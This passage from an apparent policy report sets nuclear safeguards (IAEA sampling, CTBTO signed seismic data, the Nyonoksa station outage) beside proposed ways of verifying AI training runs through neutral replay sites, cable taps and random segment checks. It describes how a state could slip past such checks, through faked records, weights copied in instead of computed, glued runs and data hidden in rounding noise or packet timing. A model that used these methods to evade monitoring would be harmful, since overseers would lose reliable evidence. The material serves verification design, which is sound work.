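The biggest difference from a swipe is in the second step, where the operator's staff, rather than an inspector, take the sample of nuclear material. A skilled cheat could try to take powder from an untouched part of the barrel, and the inspector has to notice. Even with honest staff, uneven material can cause a larger error than anything in the laboratory. The IAEA can estimate this error because its procedures provide at least two results for each item.

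The operator keeps the rest of the material and its own measurements of it. IAEA statisticians later compare the operator's measurements with the laboratory's and with earlier results from the same part of the plant. According to *Safeguards analytical services*, a 1986 IAEA account by Deron and Wenzel, any sample left after analysis goes back to the country of origin.

Between inspections, the IAEA uses seals and cameras to watch containers it has already checked. A seal shows if someone has opened a container but does not prevent it. In 2009 inspectors removed and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place. They have to return an older type of seal to Vienna for examination, but the IAEA is gradually replacing it with one they can check on the spot.

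### How long a result takes

Speed matters more for samples of declared material than for swipes. Dust on a surface can still reveal work from the previous year, but an operator who has diverted uranium can process it while the sample is being shipped. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month.

Laboratory analysis barely fits into that period. In a trial at a reprocessing plant in 1985, the IAEA obtained results within 30 days of sampling, but only by using a special transport procedure that relied on its diplomatic privileges. More recently, analysis at Seibersdorf has taken 15 days for uranium and 35 for plutonium, which does not suggest that the whole journey has become much faster. The IAEA tracks every stage with performance indicators to find delays, and these would presumably also reveal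 a partner laboratory that held up awkward samples.

Inspectors' portable instruments give immediate results and can detect a large, sudden diversion. Laboratories are better suited to detecting slow thefts, where a wait of a few weeks matters less. Where the IAEA wants both speed and precision, it moves the analysis to the plant. At enrichment plants, inspectors can use the transportable COMPUCEA system to measure uranium without shipping samples. The joint laboratory at Rokkasho handled around 80 samples a year in 2012 and had room for 350 once the reprocessing plant was fully operating.

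### What inspectors cannot reach

A laboratory can analyse only what an inspector was able to collect, and events in Iran show how much this can leave out. On 12 June 2025 the Iranian government informed the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began a 12-day campaign of attacks that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA halted its checks at once and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists seven facilities with nuclear material among those the attacks affected.

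Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all declared facilities, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. By the end of February 2026 inspectors had made at least one visit to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but had not visited any of the bombed ones. Then a new war broke out, and the IAEA again stopped all its fieldwork. The fieldwork resumed with a single inspection at Bushehr around the beginning of June.

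Little had changed by the time the IAEA's board met in November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. In its latest report, the IAEA encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

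The bombed facilities had held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors last verified before the attacks. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the board in June that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material (IAEA (2026)). This means the IAEA no longer has the unbroken series of inspections, seals and camera recordings that let it vouch for the material. By November the gap had lasted about 17 months, while the IAEA's target is to detect a diversion within one month.

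Satellite images have filled little of the gap. The IAEA has regularly seen vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, but it could not tell what they were doing. It does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

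Later access could recover part of what the IAEA has missed. The idea of taking swipes came from a bombed plant in Iraq, where inspectors could not collect ordinary samples, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. They found traces of uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Inspectors who gained access to three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at each, according to the IAEA. If Iran opens the bombed sites, swipes could show what kinds of uranium were once there. Inspectors would still have to find the containers, weigh them and sample their contents to establish where the 440 kilograms are now.

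## How does the test-ban organisation run its International Data Centre?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. An explosion shakes the ground, sends low-pitched sound through the air or the sea and may release radioactive dust and gas. A worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), records these signals, and the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna collects and analyses the recordings. Nearly everything that reaches the IDC is a digital file, as a training record would be, whereas Seibersdorf receives physical samples. Sealed bags and bottles cannot protect digital files, because anyone can copy or edit a file without leaving a visible trace.

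### A data centre under a treaty that is not in force

Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces the treaty's text, which provides for a Conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 51 elected states and a Technical Secretariat that includes the IDC. None of these bodies exists yet. The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it.

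Until then, a Preparatory Commission of all signatories, also called the CTBTO, runs the system. Its Provisional Technical Secretariat began work in March 1997 and includes the IDC as a division. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 187 signatories, and New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* reports 178 ratifications. Signatories already receive the data, but no state can demand an on-site inspection because there is no Executive Council to decide on the request. Governments have built and used a joint data centre for almost thirty years without a binding treaty. The United States and China take part although neither has ratified it.

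The budget for 2026 is US$139.31 million, nominally the same as in 2025, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. Most of it comes from compulsory contributions, and the treaty divides the costs according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. At the end of 2025, only 104 states had paid that year's contribution in full, and the CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of the money due, down from about 94 percent a year earlier. Once the treaty is in force, a state that owes two full years' contributions will normally lose its vote.

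The secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). At the end of that year, 325 people held fixed-term appointments, including 103 in the IDC's division. CTBTO tells applicants that it appoints only nationals of signatory states and holds them to the standards of conduct for international civil servants. Governments can also lend the organisation experts free of charge, as they do to the IAEA.

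Staff on fixed-term appointments can stay for at most seven years, according to a CTBTO vacancy notice. This rotation spreads posts among the member states and keeps any small group from controlling a system for decades. It also forces analysts to leave once they have become highly experienced.

### States own the stations, the CTBTO owns the centre

The complete IMS will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Of the stations, 170 are seismic and measure ground movement, and 80 are radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles from the air. Another 60 measure infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, and 11 detect sound in the oceans. The treaty lists them all, so a state cannot quietly leave out an inconvenient location.

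By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified that 293 stations met its technical requirements. It certified another, an infrasound station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026. Technicians from the University of Alaska Fairbanks built that station for the United States, according to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

The host state usually operates the station, often through a university, an earthquake institute or a ministry. The CTBTO pays for much of the equipment and upkeep, and in 2025 it helped maintain or repair more than 130 stations. However, hosts must pay for the 120 auxiliary seismic stations themselves. Poorer countries have found this difficult, so the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped some of them.

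The CTBTO also relies on host states for access. An agreement with the host state normally exempts the CTBTO's equipment from taxes and customs duties and gives the organisation legal immunities, but only 50 of the 89 host states have signed one. A replay site that needs replacement chips would likewise depend on its host's customs officers.

The CTBTO itself runs the IDC and the communications network that links it to the stations. Governments receive the results through their own national data centres. The CTBTO gives these centres a software package, "NDC in a box", so that countries without their own specialists in nuclear monitoring can also read the data.

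National data centres also give software to the IDC. Norway's has given it a monitoring program, and the American one has provided an analysis program, which 25 national data centres have tried out. Member states review important changes, which might reassure an outsider worried that a donor could hide something in its software. In 2025 their experts examined a machine-learning program called NET-VISA over six presentations. A working group of the member states then let the IDC use it as the new starting point for its analysts.

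### From a seismometer to a bulletin

*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) traces the data from the sensor to the IDC. At a typical seismic station, an instrument in a vault or borehole measures ground movement at least 40 times a second, and a recorder adds the exact time. The station packs the measurements into blocks of ten seconds or less.

The station then attaches a digital signature to each block of data. A device at the station calculates a hash of the data, as in the commitments used for training replay, and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly these data, but they can't use the public key to sign anything. If someone changes a single measurement before the data reach Vienna, the check fails.

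The signature does not protect the instrument, so the station also reports whether the vault or borehole lid is open. In the newer of the two data formats, blocks carry consecutive numbers that make gaps easy to find. The station keeps at least seven days of data in case the connection fails. When the connection returns, the station sends the newest measurements first, then the older ones.

Most data blocks travel by satellite, mobile network or cable and must reach Vienna within five minutes. In 2025 the network was available 96.6 percent of the time, below its 99.5 percent target. The CTBTO blames long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6 percent.

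At the IDC, computers search each station's record for signals and work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. They use the differences in arrival time to locate it. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, member states get a first automatic list of events after one hour. The IDC then requests data from auxiliary stations, mainly those within about 3,300 kilometres of the event, and sends out improved lists after four and six hours. Analysts check and correct the automatic results and publish a Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days.

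Most of these events are earthquakes. The IDC's most effective test for distinguishing them from explosions compares two measures of size, one based on waves that pass through the Earth's interior and one based on waves that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion are equally large on the first measure, the explosion is smaller on the second. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can place a bomb.

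Seismic data cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. The IDC needs radioactive particles or gases for that, and these may take days or weeks to drift to a station. Its analysts use weather data to trace them back to possible places of origin, and governments then decide for themselves what happened.

Floyd (2025) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the system "has successfully detected all six declared nuclear tests conducted this century". This is a good record, but North Korea conducted and announced all six tests, so they provide little evidence of whether the system would detect a small explosion that a state muffled and kept secret. The treaty's negotiators compared designs for the network using a benchmark explosion of one kiloton, equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT.

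### Every signatory can repeat the analysis

The CTBTO regards the data as the property of its member states. Every signatory has the right to all the raw measurements and the IDC's lists and bulletins, which it can download through a secure account. The CTBTO therefore depends less on its analysts' honesty than the IAEA does. If someone at the IDC left an explosion out of a bulletin, the American, Chinese and Russian national data centres could each find it in the raw data.

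The IAEA's staff, by contrast, interpret swipes in confidence, and other governments have to trust them. The approaches differ in large part because a swipe can reveal how a plant works, which its owner may legitimately want to hide, whereas seismic waves from an explosion cross borders without the government's consent, and other countries can record them with their own instruments.

A replay facility could distribute hashes, logs and verdicts as freely as the IDC distributes its bulletins. A frontier model's checkpoint, like the swipe, could not be shared that freely, so a government that doubted a verdict could not repeat the replay itself.

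The CTBTO does not give the public general access to its data, and the treaty requires it to protect confidential information about civil and military sites. Researchers need a contract, and only 28 were active in December 2025. Some governments make little use of their rights to the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to help those without the means to use it, and 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre in that time. Those states previously had to rely on the IDC's analysts or on friendly governments.

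### Who holds the signing keys?

States can only check each other's data if they trust the signatures. In 1996, when the treaty was new, the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories published *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, which recommended public keys for agreements with many parties. Under a simpler system where the sender and recipient share one secret key, every state able to check a station's data could also forge it.

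The private key is stored at the station, so it is often in the country being monitored. The device that holds it resists and reports attempts to tamper with it. The CTBTO issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular station, and local staff take part in the process. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced a course in April 2026 at which operators nominated by their governments would learn to generate a station's keys, request the certificate from the CTBTO and install it.

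An operator who copied the private key could sign invented data. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an international monitoring body tried to prevent this. They don't name the body, but its sensors, its national data centres and the date of the project all fit the CTBTO. A team at the station watched the device generate its keys, then signed a message containing the public key and sent it to a central office. Several authorised people there had to approve the request before the system issued a certificate, so bribing one would not have been enough.

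The designers first considered enforcing this rule mathematically, by splitting the power to sign certificates among several people so that it works only when enough of them cooperate. But several governments worried about spreading encryption technology and preferred a signature standard whose keys could in principle be used only for signing. No practical method of splitting the signing power existed for that standard, so the project relied on office procedures.

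Failed signatures raised an alarm at the data centre, and national data centres could check the signatures independently. Some users, especially those who didn't understand the system well, found it excessively cumbersome. A replay facility would probably draw similar complaints, because it too would need several people for tasks that one person could do faster.

A valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the data since the device signed them. If the host state feeds the device a false signal, the device will sign a false record. For seismic data, the best protection against this is the other stations. A host hiding a large explosion would have to explain why its own station recorded nothing while stations in neighbouring countries did. A training run sends out no waves that a neighbour could record, so a false training record with valid signatures would be harder to expose. The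 signature would have to come from a device close to the chips, and the verifier would have to trust that device.

### The sixteen radionuclide laboratories

At a station that looks for radioactive particles, a pump draws at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day through a filter. The filter sits for up to a day while short-lived natural radioactivity fades. A detector then measures it for at least 20 hours, and the station sends the result to Vienna. The IDC sorts the results into five levels. Level 5 means the filter may hold several substances that a nuclear explosion produces. Such a sample automatically goes to two laboratories, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*.

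The treaty provides for 16 radionuclide laboratories, which national institutions run and the CTBTO pays per analysis. *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues, lists the operators, including the Beijing Radionuclide Laboratory, Russia's defence ministry, the American Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which also analyses swipes for the IAEA. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 14 of the 16 laboratories to analyse particles and five to analyse radioactive gases as well.

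For a Level 5 sample, station staff cut the filter in two and send one half to the nearest laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random. The host state may exclude up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, or at most three of the 14, according to Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues in *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*. Russia, for example, could keep a sample away from the American, British and French laboratories, but it could not ensure that the random half went to a friendly laboratory.

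The CTBTO used this network after North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017. It had selected laboratories re-analyse three samples from a Russian station at Ussuriysk, downwind of North Korea (Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of IMS radionuclide station and laboratory measurements*).

Level 5 samples are rare, so most of the laboratories' work is routine checks. Each certified station usually sends one filter every three months to a laboratory, which measures it again. The comparison uses beryllium-7, a naturally occurring radioactive substance found on nearly every filter. In 2023 and 2024, the station and laboratory measurements agreed for about 87 percent of the routine samples. For high-priority samples, which include routine filters sent as a drill, they agreed for only 53 percent.

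The second figure is less serious than it looks, because it rests on just 15 samples and, as Nizamska and colleagues point out, the dust may be spread unevenly over the filter, so the two halves can contain different amounts. That matters less if the question is whether the filter holds any traces of a nuclear explosion. A replay facility that sent the same segment to two clusters of matched hardware could not attribute a discrepancy to differences between the samples, because two copies of a digital file are identical.

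The laboratories have to pass a proficiency test every year, and over the past decade 95 percent of the particle results passed. CTBTO staff also visit each laboratory about every three years and usually find 10 to 20 things to correct. In 2023 and 2024 the CTBTO had to cancel 46 analyses, mostly because samples got lost, spent too long in transit or failed to get through customs.

### The silence after the Nyonoksa explosion

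On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Radiation levels rose in the region. American analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm it.

Dubna and Kirov, the two Russian radionuclide stations closest to the site, stopped transmitting two days later. Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019) reports that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data by 13 August. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) also gives five silent stations, but The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) gives four. Two of the stations were transmitting again by 20 August.

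Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Many analysts suspected that Russia had switched them off, since its defence ministry runs them. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) examined how likely it was that so many would fail together. The CTBTO requires radionuclide stations to deliver at least 95 percent of their data. If each of the seven stations were down 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least five being down at once would be about six in a million. A fault in a shared network could make this far more likely, so the calculation casts doubt on separate breakdowns but does not prove that anyone ordered the stations to be switched off.

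Although some data were missing, one seismic and three infrasound stations had recorded the explosion, as the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* notes, and the CTBTO had said so publicly by 10 August. The missing data might have shown the mixture of radioactive substances in the air, a clue to the type of weapon. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said his staff were still analysing data from stations on or near the possible path of a radioactive cloud, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. Those stations could help only if the wind carried enough material to them.

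Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also defended the gap on legal grounds, saying that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO had no mandate to look into weapons development. He had a point about the mandate, because the accident was not a nuclear test. But the case also showed that a host can use its control of a station to withhold data. Signatures and certificates make it hard to send false data unnoticed, but they cannot force a host to send any. The CTBTO could see at once which stations had stopped transmitting, yet could do little more than ask their operators about it. In a replay agreement, the parties could count a missing file as a failed test, though this would sometimes penalise a party for a genuine breakdown.

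### Russia leaves the treaty's ratifiers but keeps its stations

President Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023 to give Russia the same options as the United States, which never ratified it, according to Ghana News Agency's *Putin formally lifts Russian ban on nuclear weapons testing*. Russia did not withdraw its signature. Its foreign ministry said Russia would stay in the Preparatory Commission and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, according to The Independent's *Russia stays committed to nuclear test ban treaty after withdrawing ratification*.

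Russia's stations appear to have stayed in the system. Russia had finished its last one, at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk, shortly before the withdrawal, and the Arms Control Association reported afterwards that it was transmitting. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in late 2024 that 32 Russian stations were providing data, according to Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*.

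Russia and the CTBTO continued to cooperate in 2025. The CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, worked on renewing stations at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino, and urgently bought equipment for another radionuclide station that was out of action or close to it. A government that wanted to leave the network would probably not have let the CTBTO renew its stations, though this doesn't prove that all 32 stations sent data without interruption.

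Russia also gains from staying. As a signatory, it receives data from every other country's stations, including those in the United States, and it would probably lose this access if it left the organisation altogether. The IAEA offers no comparable reward to a state that lets inspectors in, because it does not share its findings from one country's plants with another country's analysts.

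## How would a training record pass through a neutral replay facility?

A replay facility could not share its files as the CTBTO shares its data, so one side would have to believe a result without seeing the evidence for it. Harack and colleagues have published the most complete design for such a facility. It links a data centre in the prover's territory, where the training takes place, to a neutral one, where the checks are run. They know of no existing system that meets their goals, but they think existing hardware could come close.

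### Two inspected data centres

In the prover's data centre, the verifier's inspectors would compare the building with its plans, identify the hardware and trace the cables. They would do most of this work at the start, then return at random times, when the verifier suspected something, and when the prover wanted to change the equipment. Equipment changes could take much of their time, because AI chips often break down and every replacement is a chance to tamper with the hardware. Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would monitor the machines. Harack and colleagues want sensors that can detect someone opening a rack but cannot pick up what the chips compute.

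A third country or an international institution would control the neutral data centre, and the prover and verifier would both inspect and monitor it. They would also share physical control, so in normal operation nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

Baker and colleagues divide control differently in what they call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips so that it can be sure the replay is genuine. The prover controls the surroundings so that it can be sure its files stay inside. It can block cables and radio signals, for example with a metal enclosure around the room, and check that operators carry no storage devices out. Neither side then has to rely on the other for what it cares about most. However, the prover's training code has to run on the verifier's machines, which brings back the rounding problem unless those machines use the same type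 of chip as the prover's.

Harack and colleagues also want a boundary around each data centre that no data can cross unnoticed. The simplest version is an air gap, where the site has no outside connection. Couriers bring encrypted files, and the keys arrive separately. The alternative is a guarded connection, where equipment at the boundary can hash all traffic, encrypt outgoing data with one key from each party, or do both. A thief would need both keys to read a doubly encrypted file.

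Both versions have weaknesses. An air gap also cuts off the sensors that the parties would use to watch the site from outside, and Harack and colleagues leave open how anyone would then check the monitoring. With a guarded connection, a prover might hide data in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like rounding noise.

### One record from training to deletion

Suppose State A trains a model in such a data centre, and State B later asks about the segment between checkpoints 41 and 42. Under the design of Harack and colleagues, with some details from Baker's group, the files could move as follows.

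1. Before training, A and B agree on a source of random numbers. A derives the starting weights from it, so B can later check that checkpoint 0 is not a model that A had already trained in secret. A can shuffle the training data in the same way, which makes it much harder to prepare a misleading sequence in advance.
2. During training, equipment in A's data centre hashes the data, the code and each checkpoint. Both states receive the hashes, and A keeps the files. The hashes can come from security functions in the chips, from the network equipment, or from both in parallel.
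3. After training, B picks the segment at random.
4. A encrypts checkpoint 41 and the data, code and settings for the segment in such a way that only one particular machine at the neutral site can open them. It then sends them there.
5. That machine decrypts the files and checks them against the hashes from step 2.
6. A and B review the program that will run the check. The site's machines then repeat the training and compare the outcome with A's commitment to checkpoint 42.
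7. Both states learn whether the two match, and nothing else.
8. The site erases the files, and both states verify this.

In step 6, the replaying machines may hold the hash of checkpoint 42, because nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but they must not hold the checkpoint itself, which they could copy. If the test requires an exact match, A does not need to bring checkpoint 42. If the test allows small differences, the site needs the checkpoint to measure them and must keep it on a separate machine until the replaying machines have committed to their result.

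The answer in step 7 is a single bit, so even 300 answers come to fewer than 40 bytes, far too little to smuggle out any useful part of a model. Harack and colleagues would also allow human assessors to examine files when programs cannot settle a question. They too would send only one bit per judgement, for example with a flag that observers can see from far outside the site. The assessors' memory is the weak point, because the parties cannot erase it and check that it is gone, as they can with a computer's.

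In a stricter variant, A's data centre would lock the finished model with two keys, one from A and one from B, and B would hand over its key only after the check. A could not use the model until then, so it would have good reason to answer B's questions quickly. But B could also hold back its key to delay a rival's most valuable project. Without the two-key lock, A may prefer a late check, when its files are less sensitive, while B will want an early one, before A has had much time to profit from a violation.

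This process works best for training on a fixed set of files. According to Harack and colleagues, the design cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. A model that searched the web during training would find different pages when the site repeated the segment months later. A would have to record every page, and B would have to believe that the recorded pages were real. Training on data that the model generates as it goes causes a related difficulty, because A cannot shuffle data that do not exist yet.

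### The record beside a nuclear sample

Most of these steps have a counterpart in the way the IAEA handles samples, but none of the counterparts is exact.

| Purpose | Nuclear sample | Training record | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | An inspector wipes a surface in the plant. | A device on the cables hashes the data that pass through. | Dust from last year's work may still be there. A cable holds no trace of last year's traffic, so the device must be in place during training. |
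| Revealing changes | A seal shows whether someone has opened the bag. | A hash shows whether someone has changed the file. | A thief who takes a cloth leaves a gap. A thief who copies a file leaves the hash intact. |
| Getting a second opinion | Two laboratories measure replicate cloths from one surface. | Two clusters replay the same segment. | Each cloth is separate evidence from the plant. Both clusters use the same files, so they can expose a faulty machine but not a false record. |
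| Preventing a convenient answer | A code hides the sample's origin from the analysts. | The replaying machines do not hold checkpoint 42. | So few states train frontier models that the files may reveal their owner. A also knows the answer and could hide it in the files it supplies. |
| Answering later questions | The laboratory archives part of the dissolved sample. | A stores its checkpoints. | The archive is outside the inspected state's control. The checkpoints are in its hands, and it can lose or delete them. |
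| Closing the case | The IAEA returns what is left of a nuclear material sample. | The neutral site erases the files. | A state can weigh what comes back. It cannot see directly that no copy of a file remains. |

A training record has some advantages over a nuclear sample. A site can replay a digital segment as often as anyone wants, whereas bulk analysis destroys the cloth. A file also does not absorb moisture or lose material in transit. The record's main disadvantages are that theft leaves no trace and that nearly all the evidence comes from the party under inspection.

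### Taking evidence from the cables

A matching hash does not show that the file describes what the chips did. If A declared a run on a tenth of its chips and used the rest for a forbidden one, every replay would still succeed. A plant operator can similarly mislead inspectors by supplying uranium powder from the wrong part of a barrel. Inspectors avoid this with swipes by choosing the surface and wiping it themselves.

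A network tap, the digital counterpart of a swipe, takes evidence directly from a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all traffic in both directions. B receives the hashes, and A keeps the data. B can later challenge any hash, and A must then send the matching data to a separate verification site, which replays the computation.

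Neither state has to trust a processor the other supplied. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any electronics, give A a copy of everything sent to B. A can therefore recalculate the hashes and see that B is receiving nothing else. Inspectors still have to make sure that no other cable or hidden transmitter bypasses the splitters.

A could also try to hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in header fields that senders can fill freely. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. If one state supplied the random numbers, it could encode messages in them, so both states commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. Neither state can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

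Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much to develop as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is modest for an arms-control instrument. But they designed it mainly for the traffic between a language model and its users, so it would capture only part of what matters for training. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another, and these data never reach the edge of the data centre. Taps at the edge therefore could not show that a forbidden run was taking place. They are meant to stop A from getting the results out unnoticed, but A could still leave a forbidden model inside the data centre and wait for the agreement to end.

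Taps inside the data centre would capture more, but each could store only a random sample. Baker and colleagues put the flow between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second for each tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The flow between individual chips is about ten times larger, and some of the connections are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Harack and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, recording only what enters and leaves each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work closely together.

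Even with a good sample of this traffic, working out whether a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Counting the chips' total operations helps but leaves room for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of $10^{25}$ operations for which the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The difference can be innocent, because chips often recalculate intermediate values to save memory. But a prover could also falsely claim to have done this and use the spare capacity for something else.

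### How many segments must the site replay?

Suppose a share $p$ of the segments in A's record is false. A segment that B picks at random is then genuine with probability $1-p$. If B picks $n$ segments, the probability that all of them are genuine is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that B picks at least one false segment is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one segment in a hundred is false and B picks 300, the chance of picking at least one false segment is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. If one in ten is false, 29 picks are enough to reach 95 percent, while a rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000. In general, B needs about $3/p$ picks, where $p$ is the fraction of segments that are false. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a longer training run does not by itself require more replays.

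The calculation assumes that a replay always detects a false segment and never flags a genuine one. False alarms need their own procedure. If replays missed half of the false segments they tested, 300 replays would have only a 78 percent chance of catching at least one if 1 percent of all segments were false, and B would need about 600 replays to restore that chance to 95 percent.

A prover could make a replay miss a violation entirely. Baker and colleagues describe training code that copies new weights from a file disguised as training data instead of calculating them. A replay of this code would reproduce the checkpoint perfectly, so the site would have to examine the code as well as run it. One suggestion is that A submit its code in standard parts, such as one to measure the model's error, one to calculate the direction of the change and one to update the weights. The site would isolate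 these parts and connect them with B's own software. A could then no longer just overwrite the weights, although it might still find a subtler trick. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

Random sampling is also unlikely to catch "gluing", in which A trains two models and presents the first half of one run and the second half of the other as a single run. Only the segment at the join would be false. If the run had 10,000 segments, replaying 300 at random would have a 3 percent chance of including that one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as checking whether the weights jump abruptly.

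### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to show the scale of the task. A trains on 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. Each checkpoint takes up 16 terabytes, or 16 bytes for each of the model's trillion weights. The neutral site has 5,000 chips and replays 300 segments.

| | 10,000 segments | 100,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per segment | about 14 minutes | about 86 seconds |
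| Work per segment | 1,000 chip-days | 100 chip-days |
| Work for 300 replays | 300,000 chip-days | 30,000 chip-days |
| Time at the neutral site | 60 days | 6 days |
| Storage for all checkpoints | 160 petabytes | 1.6 exabytes |

With 10,000 segments, the replays take 3 percent as much computation as the original run. Running each replay on two separate clusters would double that. The figures assume that 5,000 chips can reproduce what 100,000 computed, which may not be possible to the last digit.

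Shorter segments cut the replay time from 60 days to 6, but A has to keep ten times as many checkpoints, and the shorter segments help only against some violations. If A trained on forbidden data for one unbroken 1 percent of the run, about 1 percent of the segments would be false at either length, and 300 replays would be equally likely to catch it. But if A slipped in doctored data at 100 scattered moments, 100 segments would be false at either length. That is 1 percent of 10,000 segments but only 0.1 percent of 100,000, so the chance of detection with 300 replays would fall from 95 percent to 26 percent. To restore the 95 percent chance, B would need about 3,000 of the shorter replays, which would again take 60 days.

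A could reduce the storage in two ways. If its training were exactly repeatable, it could hash every checkpoint, keep every tenth and recalculate the others when B asked for them. This would save 90 percent of the space but require some extra computing. Alternatively, B could choose soon after each hash arrived, so that A had to keep only the chosen files. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for data from a model's users. But A would then learn at once which false segments B had not chosen, and B could not go back to check them if it became suspicious later.

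Choosing segments during the run would also shorten the wait at the end. In 100 days, the site's 5,000 chips can do 500,000 chip-days of work, more than the 300,000 that the longer replays need, so the site could keep pace with the training and finish soon after it. A would then find the double lock on the finished model easier to accept, since it would otherwise have to leave the new model unused for 60 days, which is a long time. However, A would have to send out files during the run, when they are probably most sensitive.

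Transferring the files would take less time than the replay itself. Sending 300 checkpoints takes about four and a half days at 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed for a single link at a data centre's edge. Testing every segment, even with tests that need little computing, would mean sending all 160 petabytes, which would take almost five months over the same connection. The site would need more connections, or A would have to send only the weights rather than the full training state. The parties could also run these tests inside A's data centre, if B trusted the machines there.

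### What does not exist yet

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each part would take to develop. They thought data centres could start keeping registers of training records within a year and rated the feasibility of this as high. They estimated one to five years for partial re-running and one to six for a mutually trusted data centre, and rated the feasibility of both as medium.

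Scher and Thiergart list the data centre among the mechanisms that need an early start, partly because construction takes time and partly because the chips must be trusted. AI chips pass through many companies, and a state would want assurance that none of them had built in a hidden weakness. Scher and Thiergart think this could require years of joint technical work. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than the leading AI chips. Several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that nobody fully trusts. Scher and Thiergart also think that simpler measures, such as staff who live on site and have little outside contact, could be available sooner if governments would accept them.

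Harack and colleagues believe construction could plausibly start immediately. But they say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that letting two rivals inspect the site makes these problems harder. Several of their verification schemes depend on a neutral data centre, so they call developing one, or discovering that it is infeasible, "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

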